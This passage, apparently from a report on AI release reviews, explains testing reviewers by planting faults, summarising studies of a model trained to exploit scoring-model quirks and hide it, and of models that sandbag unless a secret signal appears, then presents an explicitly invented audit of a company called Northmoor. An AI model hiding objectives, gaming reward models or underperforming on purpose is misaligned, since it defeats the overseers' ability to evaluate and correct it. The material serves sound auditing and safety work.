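Because real failures are scarce, a company can test its review by having staff outside the review team plant a known fault, then checking whether the reviewers find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) deliberately trained a language model to have a hidden objective. Developers often train a model using a second model that scores its answers. The researchers wrote documents describing invented quirks of these scoring models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a model on the documents, then taught it to exploit the quirks and hide that it was doing so. The resulting model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned to aim for high scores from the scoring models the documents described.

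Four teams knew that the model had a worrying hidden objective and had three days to find out what it was. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. One team's failure could be bad luck, but it is a warning to companies that only let outside evaluators converse with their models.

The exercise was easier than a real review in one respect, because every team knew there was something to find. Reviewers who call every model dangerous would score perfectly in such a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by mixing models that sandbag, or hide an ability during a test, with sound ones. One group trained two models to underperform unless a secret signal was present, and gave the investigators those two along with three sound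 models, some of which had odd but harmless habits.

The investigators spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. They thought the three models that weren't sandbagging probably were, and they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two that were sandbagging.

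In a second round, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Showing Cedar a single correct answer made its scores jump, which exposed it as a sandbagger. But the investigators became less sure about the other sandbagger and classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to try the method on every model and task, but later analysis suggests it would have caught the other sandbagger. The method sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it had occurred.

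Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate how often such methods succeed. Their opponents had also designed the models to defeat the investigators, so faults that arise by accident may be easier to find. Even so, the result weakens the case for any gate that relies on reading a model's answers. *AuditBench* (2026) extends this kind of exercise to a larger and more varied set of models, to compare how well different tools find different hidden behaviours. It also notes that a model with a planted behaviour must not confess to it when asked, or the exercise becomes too easy.

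A company could test its gate in a similar way, by putting faulty and sound versions of a model into the normal review queue. One or two senior people would have to know which versions were faulty so that they could keep those versions from reaching users. The company could also plant faults in the paperwork, for example by leaving a required test out of the safety report. That would test the people who decide whether to release the model as well as those who examine it.

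The results also give a rough estimate of how many real faults the reviewers miss. Software testers call this method error seeding. If reviewers find six of eight planted faults, they are catching about 75%. If they also find nine real faults, there were probably about 12 in total, and they missed about three. This assumes that the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, which is doubtful, because staff can plant only faults they have thought of. Small exercises also prove little, because reviewers who catch all five planted faults could still be missing up to 45% of such faults.

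### An audit of ten releases

The table is from an audit of an invented company, Northmoor. "Days to decide" is the time between the last test result and the decision.

| Release | Days to decide | What the review changed | Criteria changed after results | Exceptions granted (still open) | Serious harm found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, new model | 6 | Removed web access | No | 1 (0) | None |
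| 2, update | 3 | Nothing | No | 0 (0) | None |
| 3, update | 2 | Nothing | No | 1 (0) | After 9 days |
| 4, new model | 5 | Delayed release by two weeks | No | 2 (1) | None |
| 5, update | 1 | Nothing | No | 1 (1) | None |
| 6, update | 1 | Nothing | Loosened | 2 (1) | After 70 days |
| 7, new model | 2 | Limited the first users | Tightened | 3 (2) | None |
| 8, update | 0 | Nothing | No | 1 (1) | None |
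| 9, update | 0 | Nothing | Loosened | 2 (2) | After 41 days |
| 10, new model | 1 | Nothing | Loosened | 4 (4) | None in three weeks |

Northmoor has never refused a release, but its reviews changed three of the ten, all of them new models. The reviews changed none of the six updates, and all three of the harms found later came from updates.

The reviewers also have less time to decide, with the median falling from three days in the first five releases to one day in the last five. Northmoor granted five exceptions in the first five releases, two of which are still open, and 12 in the last five, ten of which are still open. The recent exceptions have had less time to close, but seven of the 12 still open across both groups are overdue.

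Northmoor loosened its criteria after seeing the results for releases 6, 9 and 10, and two of those three later caused harm. With so few releases, a pattern at least this strong would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so the auditors didn't rely on it.

Instead, they put ten updates into the review queue, six with a planted fault and four without, and randomly gave the reviewers either one day or five days to review each one. With five days, the reviewers caught all three faults and wrongly flagged one of two sound updates. With one day, they flagged nothing and so missed all three faults. If time made no difference, there would be only a 5% chance of all three catches falling in the five-day group. The reviewers seem able to find faults but don't get enough time to do so.

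The auditors asked Northmoor to do four things:

- Allow at least five working days between the last test result and the decision, for updates as well as new models.
- Apply a loosened criterion only from the next release onwards.
- Release nothing new while any exception is past its due date.
- Review release 10 again under its original criteria, and switch off its tools until the reviewers finish.

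The last request is the most urgent. Release 10 had one day of review and has four open exceptions. It has also been on the market for less time than two of the three earlier harms took to appear.
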